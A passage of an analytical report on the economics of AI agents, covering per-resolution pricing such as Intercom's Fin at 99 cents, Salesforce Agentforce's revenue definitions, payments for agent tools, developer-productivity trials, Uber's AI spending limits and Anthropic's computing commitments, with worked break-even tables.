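|---|---|
| The customer confirms that the answer helped | Yes |
| The customer leaves after an answer without asking for more | Yes |
| Fin completes a procedure that ends in a planned handoff | Yes |
| Fin passes the customer to a person under the company's escalation rules | No |
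| A technical error stops a procedure | No |
| Fin asks a question and the customer never replies | No |
| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | No, Fin removes the charge |

Fin charges at most once per conversation, and a company can set a hard limit on its use. The refund applies only within the same conversation, so a shop probably still pays 99 cents if a customer gives up and phones the next day.

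Intercom uses its own model to decide which conversations count as resolved, according to My AskAI's *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained*. My AskAI sells a competing agent, but the concern is reasonable because Intercom charges for each resolution it counts. Suppose that out of a shop's 100 customers, 66 get the help they need, 10 leave annoyed and 24 end up with a person. Fin would charge $0.99 each for 76 resolutions, including the 10 customers who left annoyed. The shop would pay $75.24, or $1.14 for each problem that Fin solved.

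Sierra, another maker of customer-service agents, also charges for outcomes such as a resolved conversation, an extra sale or a customer who decides not to cancel. Prevented cancellations are hard to judge because some of those customers would have stayed anyway. Bear Lumen, a vendor that has compared several such schemes, thinks outcome pricing works best when the result is easy to measure. One of its examples is Chargeflow, which helps shops dispute card payments that a bank has reversed and keeps 25% of the money it recovers. Chargeflow and the shop have little to argue about because it's clear whether the money was recovered.

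### The break-even condition

A seller that charges only for successes makes money on its tokens if:

price per success > cost per attempt / success rate

Fin's cost per attempt isn't public. Suppose an agent sends four replies in a typical conversation, and for each one the model reads 10,000 tokens of instructions, help articles and earlier messages, and writes 300. At list prices without caching, the conversation costs 36.8 cents on Claude Fable 5.2 and 4.6 cents on the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

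The announcement of the Fin purchase gives an average resolution rate of 76%, but a company with poor help articles or unusually hard queries might manage only 30%. On Fable, each paid outcome would cost the seller 36.8 cents / 0.76 = 48 cents at a 76% rate and 36.8 cents / 0.30 = $1.23 at a 30% rate.

| Model and success rate | Token cost per paid outcome | Left from 99 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, 76% | $0.48 | $0.51 |
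| Fable 5.2, 30% | $1.23 | –$0.24 |
| Haiku 4.5, 76% | $0.06 | $0.93 |
| Haiku 4.5, 30% | $0.15 | $0.84 |

The seller needs a success rate of at least 37% to cover its token costs on Fable, but only 5% on Haiku. The actual break-even rates are higher, because the seller also pays for servers, support and any extra models that check the answers.

Failures may also cost more than successes, as they did in the coding tests by Bai and colleagues. If a successful conversation costs 20 cents and a failed one 60 cents, the seller spends 39 cents per paid outcome at a 76% success rate and $1.10 at 40%, and breaks even at about 43%.

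The buyer has a lot of control over the success rate. A shop that answers its easiest questions on a web page leaves only the harder ones for the agent, so the seller earns less from the same number of conversations. A seller can protect itself with a minimum fee or by turning down unsuitable customers, but both make the offer less attractive.

Small models are the best protection. Intercom once spent $250,000 a month on a single summarising task with one of OpenAI's GPT models, according to Bronsdon's *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (2026). That is what it would charge for about 253,000 outcomes. It then took a small version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained it further for the task, and switched to it. Fin now answers customers with Apex, another of Intercom's own models.

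### The seller's incentive is weaker than it looks

Under outcome pricing, the seller earns money only when the buyer benefits, which is the usual argument for it. But the seller gets so little of the benefit that offering a worse agent can still make sense.

Sacra's *AI support moves to per-resolution pricing* puts the market price at roughly $0.99 to $1.50 per resolution, compared with $10 to $15 for a query handled by a person. Suppose Fable resolves 76 of 100 queries and Haiku resolves 60. At $0.99 per resolution, a seller using Haiku collects $59.40, spends $4.60 and keeps $54.80. With Fable, it collects $75.24, spends $36.80 and keeps $38.44.

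The seller is $16 better off with Haiku. But the buyer's staff have to handle 16 more queries, which costs at least $160, and the buyer saves only $15.84 in fees. Buyers can partly correct this by comparing agents' resolution rates before they choose one. Salesforce says that Apex resolves more queries than the leading general models, and if that is right, Fin can use a model that is both cheap and good.

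Competition is a greater threat to the price. Fin has charged 99 cents since 2023, although tokens have become much cheaper. A rival whose tokens cost 6 cents per outcome could charge 20 cents and keep a 70% margin before other costs. Sacra already sees simple question answering as a commodity. It adds that Zendesk and HubSpot now build agents into their help desk software, which leads buyers to expect an agent as part of the package.

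### What Agentforce's revenue includes

Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, is a much larger business than most of its competitors, and the company publishes figures for it every quarter. Salesforce (2026) reported that Agentforce's annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts in force, was more than $1.5 billion at the end of July 2026, up more than 240% in a year.

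Three months earlier the figure was $1.2 billion, but the two aren't directly comparable. From the July quarter, Salesforce also counts Slackbot, the assistant in its workplace chat program Slack, and Headless 360, which gives outside agents access to Salesforce. Salesforce didn't publish how much these products added, so the $300 million increase could come mostly from growth or mostly from the wider definition.

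Salesforce's headline number was larger still, at nearly $3.9 billion, but it also includes Data 360, a product that combines a company's customer data. Quartr's *Salesforce (CRM) Q2 2027 earnings summary* (2026) attributes the growth partly to Informatica Cloud, which Salesforce gained by buying the data company Informatica, so the headline number is a poor measure of what customers pay for agents.

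The Agentforce name is also a poor guide to what Salesforce earns from agents. This year Salesforce (2026) regrouped all its revenue under two headings, "Agentforce Apps" and "Data 360, Platform & Other", so software it had sold for years is now counted under the agent's name. In September it removed "Agentforce" from the names of its top products, and Sales Cloud got its old name back (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names*).

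Even the $1.5 billion is small for Salesforce. At $375 million a quarter, it is 3.3% of the company's quarterly revenue of $11.3 billion. Agentforce's quarterly revenue rose by roughly $265 million over the year. Salesforce's revenue grew by 6.4% excluding Informatica, and by less than 4% excluding Agentforce as well. A year earlier, before it bought Informatica, its revenue was growing at about 9%, according to Salesforce (2025).

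One explanation is that some customers are paying for agents with money they would otherwise have spent on seats. They could also be cutting their software budgets for other reasons. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, told analysts in December that seats were "durable" (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*), but the company's forecast for the next quarter disappointed investors, and the shares fell by more than 10%.

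### Are customers using what they pay for?

By the end of October 2025, Salesforce had closed more than 18,500 Agentforce deals, about 9,500 of them paid, according to CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings*. Recurring revenue had just passed $500 million, or about $53,000 a year per paid deal.

Agentforce had processed 3.2 trillion tokens by then. At Claude Opus 5's list price for input, those tokens would have cost $16 million, about 3% of one year's recurring revenue. If they had all been output, which costs five times as much, the total would have been $80 million. Customers were therefore paying mostly for something other than tokens. Some of it must have been the connection to their own data and the controls on what an agent may do, and some was probably capacity they weren't using yet.

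TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* (August 2026) supports the second explanation. It describes customers who were still working out how to benefit from agents and doubted their data was ready for them.

Use has risen quickly since. Salesforce counts "agentic work units", its own measure of the work its agents do, and reported 3.2 billion from May to July, almost twice as many as in the previous quarter. Recurring revenue rose by only 25%, so revenue per unit fell from about 18 cents to 12. The units include work done in Slack, and the definition of the revenue changed, so the exact figures don't mean much. But customers who use what they bought are more likely to renew, though they cost Salesforce more to serve in the meantime.

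Salesforce doesn't publish a gross margin for Agentforce. Its overall gross margin was 77% in the July quarter, down from 78% a year before. The cost of providing subscriptions rose by 23% while subscription revenue rose by 12%, but more than a fifth of the extra cost was an accounting charge for companies Salesforce had bought. Any reduction in the overall margin because of agents has been small so far.

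### Fin, Sierra and Microsoft

Fin's figures are harder to interpret because the company's 30,000 customers include buyers of Intercom's older help desk, and Salesforce's announcement didn't include revenue for the agent.

The company's total can't be very large, though. In August Salesforce added $200 million to its revenue forecast for the year to January 2027 to cover Fin and Contentful, which makes software for managing web content. It expected both purchases to close within weeks, leaving four or five months of sales in that year, so the two companies together bring in about $480 million to $600 million a year. Fin's agent can account for only part of that.

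Sierra is privately held and publishes no accounts. Bear Lumen puts Sierra's recurring revenue at more than $150 million but gives no date or source, so the figure is weak evidence. Sierra is a young company with no older product, though, so the total does not include revenue from one.

The big cloud companies disclose even less. Microsoft sells Copilot Studio, a service companies use to build their own agents, but it includes the revenue in much larger totals.

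| Platform | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agentforce, April 2026 | $1.2 billion ARR | Agentforce under its earlier definition |
| Agentforce, July 2026 | More than $1.5 billion ARR | Also Slackbot and Headless 360 |
| Agentforce and Data 360, July 2026 | Nearly $3.9 billion ARR | Also data products, including Informatica Cloud |
| Fin, June 2026 | 30,000 customers | The whole company, including its older help desk |
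| Sierra, undated | More than $150 million ARR | Sierra's agents, according to Bear Lumen |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | No separate revenue | – |

Specialist companies have done well by being acquired. In addition to its $3.6 billion deal for Fin, Salesforce agreed in November to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, which automates customer service. The combined $6.3 billion is more than four times Agentforce's annual recurring revenue. Salesforce says it wanted Fin because smaller companies can set it up quickly, which suggests that Agentforce was too much work for them to set up.

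### What builders earn inside ChatGPT

In January 2024 OpenAI opened the GPT Store, a directory of customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, that anyone could make. People had already made more than 3 million of them. OpenAI promised to pay American builders according to how much people used their GPTs, and two months later it was testing payments with a small group of builders.

OpenAI announced that scheme but has not published how much it paid or how many builders received anything, so there is no reliable figure for what a GPT earns.

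At $20 each, OpenAI's 50 million paying consumers would bring in $1 billion a month. If OpenAI gave a generous 5% of that to the makers of 3 million GPTs, the average would be about $17 a month per GPT. A few popular GPTs would probably take most of the money, as usually happens with songs and videos, and the typical builder would get almost nothing.

A GPT's builder avoids the token costs that nearly wiped out Cursor's margins, because ChatGPT runs the model. But the builder earns nothing unless OpenAI shares its income or users pay elsewhere. Many GPTs are little more than a page of instructions, which a competitor can imitate in an afternoon.

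In October 2025 OpenAI introduced apps, which let a company put its own service inside a ChatGPT conversation. Companies have more to sell through these, since a travel or design company can lead users to a paid product. But again OpenAI has not published developers' total earnings from them.

Salesforce has become such a developer. Its new plugin, ChatGPTforce, lets salespeople plan meetings and update their records from ChatGPT, and Wheatley notes that Salesforce already had similar links to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Salesforce doesn't need a store to pay it, because the companies that use the plugin already pay for Salesforce, but a small developer without existing customers doesn't have that income.

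### Paid tools and agents that pay

Outside developers can also sell tools for agents to use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools. The tool's owner runs a server that describes what the tool can do, and an agent reads the description and sends requests. The owner can charge a monthly fee or a price per request.

Agents do use such connections. *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'* (Millward, 2026) reports that their use of Salesforce through MCP and typed commands rose sixfold in the July quarter. This measures traffic, not income. Salesforce includes what it earns from Headless 360 in its Agentforce total, so even a company with public accounts gives no separate figure. For small, independent tool sellers, there are no earnings data, only lists of available servers.

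Charging for a single request is awkward because ordinary card payments cost too much. If a card company takes 30 cents plus 2.9%, a seller loses money by charging one cent for a request. The seller could sell $10 of credit in advance and pay only 59 cents in fees, but then each agent's owner needs an account with every tool the agent might use.

Several companies have designed systems to avoid this. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, which uses a part of the web's standard that had gone mostly unused for decades. A server answers a request with a price, the agent pays in a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and the server sends the result. Google has proposed a protocol for payments by agents, and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have one for shopping in ChatGPT.

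These systems work, but that doesn't mean tool makers earn a living from them. Anyone can count x402 payments on a public ledger, but some will be tests, and developers can pay themselves to make a service look popular. A useful measure would be what developers receive from unrelated buyers after costs, but nobody publishes that figure.

A market might develop. Suppose a tool charges one cent and returns 2,000 tokens to an agent that runs on Fable 5.2. Caching those tokens costs the agent's owner 2 cents, and rereading them over the next 40 steps costs another 1.6 cents, so Anthropic collects more than three times as much as the tool's seller for the same answer. But a better tool that saves the agent ten steps would save its owner at least 36 cents, so the seller could charge 10 cents and still leave the owner better off.

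### Is there room for small sellers?

Apple and Google take a commission of up to 30% in their phone app stores, but a small developer gets access to a huge number of phone owners and a working way to charge them. The GPT Store offered developers an audience but no way to charge it, and x402 provides only a way to pay.

Agents also weaken a small seller's position in a way that phones don't. An agent may choose a tool on its owner's behalf each time it needs one, whereas a phone owner picks an app and often stays with it. The company that controls the agent can therefore favour its own tools or its partners'. It can also see which tools are popular and build the same functions into the platform, as the help desk makers have done with question answering.

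On the other hand, a platform can't easily copy private data, a licence, or a long relationship with customers. Chargeflow, which charges 25% of the money it recovers, also shows that a specialist can charge for a result whose value is obvious. Fin and Cresta are less encouraging examples, because neither was small when Salesforce bought it, and a high sale price isn't evidence that a company made a profit.

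A small seller probably has a better chance if it sells directly to businesses. With 100 customers that each need 500 resolved queries a month, it would collect $49,500 a month at 99 cents per resolved query and spend about $3,000 on Haiku's tokens, assuming a 76% success rate. That could support a few employees. But it would have to win those customers from help desks that already include an agent, and if competition forced the price down to 20 cents, it would collect only $10,000 a month.

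## Do buyers get back more than they spend?

A company that uses Fin can compare the 99 cents it pays per resolved query with the $10 to $15 it costs to have a person handle one. Buyers of coding agents can't make this comparison, because they pay for seats or tokens and their own programmers have to judge whether the results are good.

An agent pays for itself if the work a company accepts from it is worth more than the model fees plus the time people spend directing the agent and checking and fixing its work. Companies get an invoice for the fees but usually have no record of the time, which often costs more.

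### The cost of an accepted change

If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost is:

cost per accepted change = (charge per attempt + checking cost) / acceptance rate

Claude Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at its high setting on FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's test of whether maintainers would accept an AI's code. Suppose a programmer who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour directing and checking each attempt, and accepts half of them. Each accepted change then costs ($6.72 + $50) / 0.5 = $113.44, of which $13.44 goes to Anthropic.

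| What changes | Cost per accepted change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $113.44 |
| The model costs twice as much | $126.88 |
| The model is free | $100.00 |
| The programmer needs only 15 minutes per attempt | $63.44 |
| The programmer accepts 75% of attempts | $75.63 |
| The model is free, but the programmer accepts only 25% | $200.00 |

Doubling the model's price raises the cost of a change by 12%, while halving the checking time cuts it by 44%. The most expensive option in the table is a free model that fails more often.

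The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, which is often wrong. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, none of the eight models solved 100 of the 500 problems, and a company that kept paying for attempts at those would have got nothing. A more realistic plan is to let the agent try once and have the programmer do the task by hand if it fails. The attempt is then worthwhile if:

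acceptance rate > (charge per attempt + checking cost) / cost of doing the task by hand

At the same $6.72 per attempt, the agent needs these acceptance rates to break even:

| Time by hand | Checking time | Lowest acceptance rate that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 57% |
| 1 hour | 6 minutes | 17% |
| 3 hours | 30 minutes | 19% |
| 3 hours | 2 hours | 69% |
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 26% |

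An agent that succeeds only a quarter of the time can still save money on a long task that is quick to check. But an agent that succeeds half the time loses money on a one-hour fix that takes half an hour to check.

### How often would a maintainer say yes?

FrontierCode 2.0 is the closest thing to a public acceptance rate. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. The agent gets an informal request and has to infer what the maintainer would want. For example, if the bug in the request also exists elsewhere in the code, a thorough agent fixes both. Lu, Pan and colleagues argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) that models can already write correct code, so the harder question is whether they write good code.

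Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, when the test came out in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

Its 49.1% score is the average mark across its solutions, not the share of its changes that maintainers would accept. Each solution is marked against a list of criteria and gets zero if it fails any of the most important ones, called blocking criteria. If the solutions that met all the blocking criteria earned 80% of the marks on average, about 61% of solutions met them.

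The test is also harsher than real work in some ways. The agent works alone on a single issue, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes for the previous version, so it gets no feedback. A programmer would normally say what was wrong and ask for another try. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, partly because Cognition's checks found small flaws in the original. Some changes that a busy maintainer accepted would therefore lose marks.

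But FrontierCode leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know. It doesn't measure what a change is worth, so a perfect solution to a problem that no customer has would score 100%. It also doesn't measure how long a person takes to check the change, or what happens a year later when someone else has to modify the code.

A buyer who relies on automated tests instead will probably overestimate the acceptance rate. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR (2026) reported in March that the maintainers judged about half of them not good enough to merge. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. The agents tested also had no chance to respond to criticism. But a company that counted every passing change as accepted would have underestimated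 its cost per accepted change by about half.

Cheap models' scores fall the most when the work gets harder. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% on FrontierCode 1.1 to 17.7% on the second version, while Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%. If we treat the scores as acceptance rates, which is only roughly right, and assume Kimi's tokens are free, each accepted change would cost $113 in checking time on the first version and $282 on the second.

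### What the trials found

The best way to measure what a tool saves is a randomised trial in which some people may use it and others may not. The earliest such trials favoured AI. Peng and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), asked 95 programmers to write a small web server, and those with GitHub Copilot finished in 56% less time. Cui and colleagues then combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, covering 4,867 developers, and found that those with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks.

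METR's trial in early 2025 had the opposite result. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. When it was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, but afterwards the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

The results don't necessarily conflict. A programmer who has maintained a project for years already knows where everything is, so an assistant helps them less than it helps someone writing a small program from scratch. But all these trials tested tools that are now outdated, and most predate agents that can work alone for an hour.

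METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, according to METR (2026). Both estimates are consistent with no effect. The first ranges from 38% less time to 9% more.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

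Such omissions can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer submits 20 tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, but leaves out one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial would show no time saved. With that task included, the developer needs 42 hours with AI and 60 without, a saving of 30%.

METR also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away some of the people most attached to AI. Other participants ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

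The effect of AI varies widely between tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers had some idea of where AI would help, even though they were bad at judging how much. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%.

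Suppose a programmer spends 80 hours a month, half of a normal working month, on tasks like these. At $100 an hour, the estimates are worth:

| Estimate | Hours saved a month | Value |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | –15.2 | –$1,520 |
| METR's second trial, new developers | 3.2 | $320 |
| TFD, all tasks | 4.8 | $480 |
| TFD, tasks where developers expected a large saving | 9.6 | $960 |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | 14.4 | $1,440 |

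Any of the positive estimates would easily cover the $92 that the average active user spends through the Requesty gateway. They would not cover a bill of several thousand dollars, but an agent from late 2026 should save more time than the tools in the trial did.

### Why more code is not more value

Programmers report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question.

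Both claims can be true of the same person. Suppose a programmer now does three months' work in one. The first month's worth is what the programmer would have done anyway. If the other two months' worth is only a fifth as valuable per month, because nobody had thought it worth doing before, the programmer's total output is worth 1.4 times what it was. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard, which would once have taken a long time but isn't very important to the project.

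Even the lower figures are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who like AI may have been more likely to answer. Seven respondents claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two of METR's measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains of any group.

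Respondents also said, looking back, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. The trial's participants were different people, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about what respondents say about 2026.

Anthropic reported that its model Mythos raised the number of lines of code its staff merged eightfold, while the staff estimated that their productivity rose around fourfold. Each line adds to maintenance costs, and an agent may write 200 lines where a careful programmer would write 40.

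A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI use increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a much smaller effect on releases, the versions of a program published for people to use (*Where is the acceleration of science?*, an economics blog post, 2026). Releases are an imperfect measure of output too, since one can contain a single fix or a hundred new features.

Part of the explanation is that faster coding speeds up only some of the work of making software. Dubach (2026), another blogger, puts writing code at 25% to 35% of that work. The rest includes deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If coding is 30% of the work and a team does it ten times as fast, the team saves 27% of its time and can finish about 37% more software. It gains less if the extra code also needs more review. Agents can also help with testing and review, but that would raise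 the gain only if people trust them enough to stop doing those jobs themselves.

### When a person becomes better value

Few studies count both the cost of the agent and the cost of the person. METR (2026) tried this in July on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Based on interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to make the training 1% faster, and it valued that time at roughly $2,500.

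METR then ran agents on the same problem and looked for the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person would have achieved as much for the same money. It ranged from $0 to $3,000 across six runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains vanished when METR measured them again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thinks only about 70% of the best models' changes were fit to merge.

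Agents did best at the start of a job, when there were easy improvements to find. An invented example shows why this matters to a buyer. Each 1% improvement costs $2,500 from a person, and gets steadily more expensive from an agent:

| Improvement | Agent's cost for this step | Agent's total | Person's total | Saved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1% | $500 | $500 | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| Second 1% | $1,500 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
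| Third 1% | $3,500 | $5,500 | $7,500 | $2,000 |
| Fourth 1% | $4,500 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

The expenditure horizon here is $10,000, but a company that spends that much on the agent saves nothing. It would have done better to hand the job to a person after the second improvement.

In most of METR's runs, 70% to 90% of the cost came from experiments on rented chips, so the dollar figures don't carry over to ordinary programming. METR also tested only one problem, and thinks its harness wasted money. The falling returns are more likely to apply elsewhere, since METR notes that agents also beat people on small budgets and lost to them on large ones in earlier tests.

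### OpenAI's own researchers

OpenAI's researchers are among the heaviest users of agents. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The researchers' use, valued at API prices, has recently been doubling about once a month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

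A researcher who uses $2,400 of AI a day can't be checking all the output the way a programmer checks a bug fix. At $6.72 per attempt, that money would buy 357 attempts a day, which would take 179 hours to check at half an hour each. Most of the money must go on very long runs, or on work that a machine can check, such as an experiment meant to improve a score.

OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to customers. Suppose each job would take three hours, or $300, by hand, and that a person does it whenever the agent fails. With the same $6.72 charge and half-hour check, the averages are:

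| Work | Success rate | Average cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | $120 | 60% |
| All such tasks, October | 46% | $219 | 27% |
| Code that serves models | 25% | $282 | 6% |
| All such tasks, March | 23% | $288 | 4% |

The saving in this example grew almost sevenfold between March and October, while the success rate doubled, because the buyer pays to check the work whether or not the agent succeeds. An agent can go from barely worth using to clearly worth using in half a year, so a company that tried agents in the spring and gave up may need to try again. But the researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, which would presumably have done worse on a random selection.

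Whether the $2,400 is good value depends on what the tokens cost OpenAI. Suppose a researcher costs the company $1 million a year, or $4,000 a working day. At list prices, the agents add 60% to that. If OpenAI's tokens cost it 15 cents on the dollar, as Anthropic's do on average, the agents add only 9%. But if OpenAI is short of machines and could have sold the same tokens to customers, the real cost is closer to the list price. An outside company would have to pay close to list price in either case, so it can't conclude from OpenAI's behaviour that spending this much would be worthwhile.

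### What Uber did when the money ran out

Uber encouraged its staff to use AI coding tools as much as they could, and ranked teams by how much they used them. It spent its entire 2026 budget for the tools in four months, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026) didn't find this very surprising, since Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone knew how popular agents would become.

A company can overspend its AI budget and still get enough in return, but Uber couldn't tell whether it had. Andrew Macdonald, its president and chief operating officer, said in May that it was hard to connect the use of AI with more useful features for customers: "that link is not there yet". The ranking by token use probably didn't help, because it gave programmers who wanted to climb it a reason to keep running the agent long after a person would be better value.

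Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each agentic coding tool, such as Cursor or Claude Code (Bloomberg, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). Someone who uses two tools can spend $3,000. The limit is less strict than it sounds, because $1,500 pays for 223 attempts at $6.72 each, and checking each one for half an hour would take 112 hours, or about 70% of the working month. Most programmers who check their agents' work would run out of time before they reached the limit.

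Rogelberg (2026) reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that by August Uber had four times as many employees using the most advanced tools, and a lower cost per token. It had improved its prompt caching, changed the default model and shown engineers what their sessions cost. Praveen Neppalli Naga, the chief technology officer, said that "the so-called tokenmaxxing era" was ending, but didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before. If four times as many users each used the same number of tokens at half the price, Uber's bill would double.

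Buyers have generally spent more on tokens even as tokens have become cheaper. Rogelberg cites the consulting firm Bain's finding that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number companies used grew by 450%. This implies that spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level. Companies in Ramp's payment data were still raising their AI spending in October 2026, though only slowly.

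Microsoft decided to cancel most of its direct Claude Code licences, as Fortune also mentions, and moved its engineers to GitHub Copilot, a product it sells. The decision is therefore weak evidence about whether Claude Code was worth its price.

Rising spending suggests that buyers expect a return, and companies can usually judge their own interests better than outsiders can. But managers at many companies were approving these bills while worrying that a competitor would move faster, and Uber, a large and technically skilled company, spent a year's budget without being able to measure the result.

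### The economy as a whole

If most buyers were gaining a lot, national productivity should eventually rise. The economist Jason Furman wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that the signs of productivity gains from AI were still "debatable and not large". Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. Those gains come from spending on AI, so they would appear even if nobody got any use out of it.

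Large gains for programmers would be hard to see in national figures anyway. Suppose the United States has two million programmers who each cost $200,000 a year, and AI makes them all 20% more productive. The extra output would be worth $80 billion, about a quarter of 1% of GDP. Furman's view therefore gives hardly any reason to doubt that coding agents pay for themselves, though it does count against the idea that AI has already transformed the whole economy.

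Profits are even weaker evidence. Rogelberg points out that the profit margins of seven large technology companies rose from 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while the rest of the S&P 500 did much worse. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank expects the wider productivity gains to take years. But a company that saves money on software may have to pass the savings on to its customers, so AI could be very useful without raising the company's margin.

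### Which buyers come out ahead?

The size of the bill matters more than any other fact about the buyer. At $100 an hour, these are the hours that AI would have to save each month to cover its price:

| Bill per person per month | Hours it must save |
|---|---|
| $20, a basic flat plan | 0.2 |
| $92, Requesty's average active user | 0.9 |
| $1,500, Uber's limit for one tool | 15 |
| $7,205, the top 1% of firms in Ramp's data, August | 72 |
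| $50,400, OpenAI's median researcher at list prices, 21 days | 504 |

To break even on either of the first two bills, a programmer needs to save less than an hour a month. Even the 4% estimate from METR's second trial implies a saving of more than three hours, so these buyers almost certainly get their money back. A programmer who spends up to Uber's limit has to do slightly better than the most favourable average in that trial, which seems likely for people who use current agents on suitable work and doubtful for everyone else.

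Nobody can save 72 hours a month just by typing less. To recoup bills that large, a company has to have agents do whole jobs that people would otherwise do, or sell what the agents produce. Some companies surely manage this, but none of the trials covers them, and surveys of people who like their tools can't establish whether buyers get back more than they spend.

The evidence of a return is strongest for long jobs whose results are quick to check, such as watching a training run or fixing a bug that an existing test can detect. It is weakest for short fixes by people who know the code well, and for code like OpenAI's serving software, where agents still fail three times out of four. Companies with good automated tests have an advantage because they can reject bad work before a programmer spends half an hour checking it. In the example at the start, if tests caught every failed attempt at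 no cost, the programmer would check only the good one, and an accepted change would cost $63.44 instead of $113.44.

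## Can the revenue survive falling prices and pay for the computing already ordered?

Uber can change how much its programmers may spend on agents from month to month, but Anthropic can't adjust its spending that quickly on most of the computers it needs to serve them. By early November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Rijo. At the end of June, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn.

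The $10.8 billion is Anthropic's "remaining performance obligations", an accounting term for sales that customers have signed for but the company hasn't delivered yet. It is a poor forecast of revenue because it leaves out metered use that customers haven't committed to, which is most of the business. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter alone was higher. But Anthropic could count on the $10.8 billion if demand collapsed, and it would pay only about 15% of the $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027.

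To make its revenue more certain, Anthropic is trying to persuade large customers to sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimum spending in exchange for cheaper tokens. Anthropic spends about 15 cents on average to serve a dollar of sales, so a further 20% discount cuts its gross profit from 85 cents to 65, or by almost a quarter.

### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of Anthropic's computing bill range from about $430 billion to $895 billion, mostly because some count only the contracts Anthropic can't cancel and others count them all. The low figure comes from *Exit Liquidity* (2026) by Ed Zitron, the critic who obtained OpenAI's accounts. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) counts $582 billion that Anthropic can't cancel, owed to Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft. An earlier figure of $518 billion comes from the leaked September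 draft that Dina (2026) described in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over $430 billion | Zitron | Commitments Anthropic can't cancel, October filing |
| $441 billion | Tully | The 70% of seven large contracts that Anthropic can't cancel |
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing only |
| $518 billion | Dina | Computing in the leaked draft, most of it not cancellable |
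| $582 billion | Scherer | Non-cancellable purchases from five suppliers, November filing |
| $630 billion | Tully | All seven large contracts |
| $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing plus chip leases |
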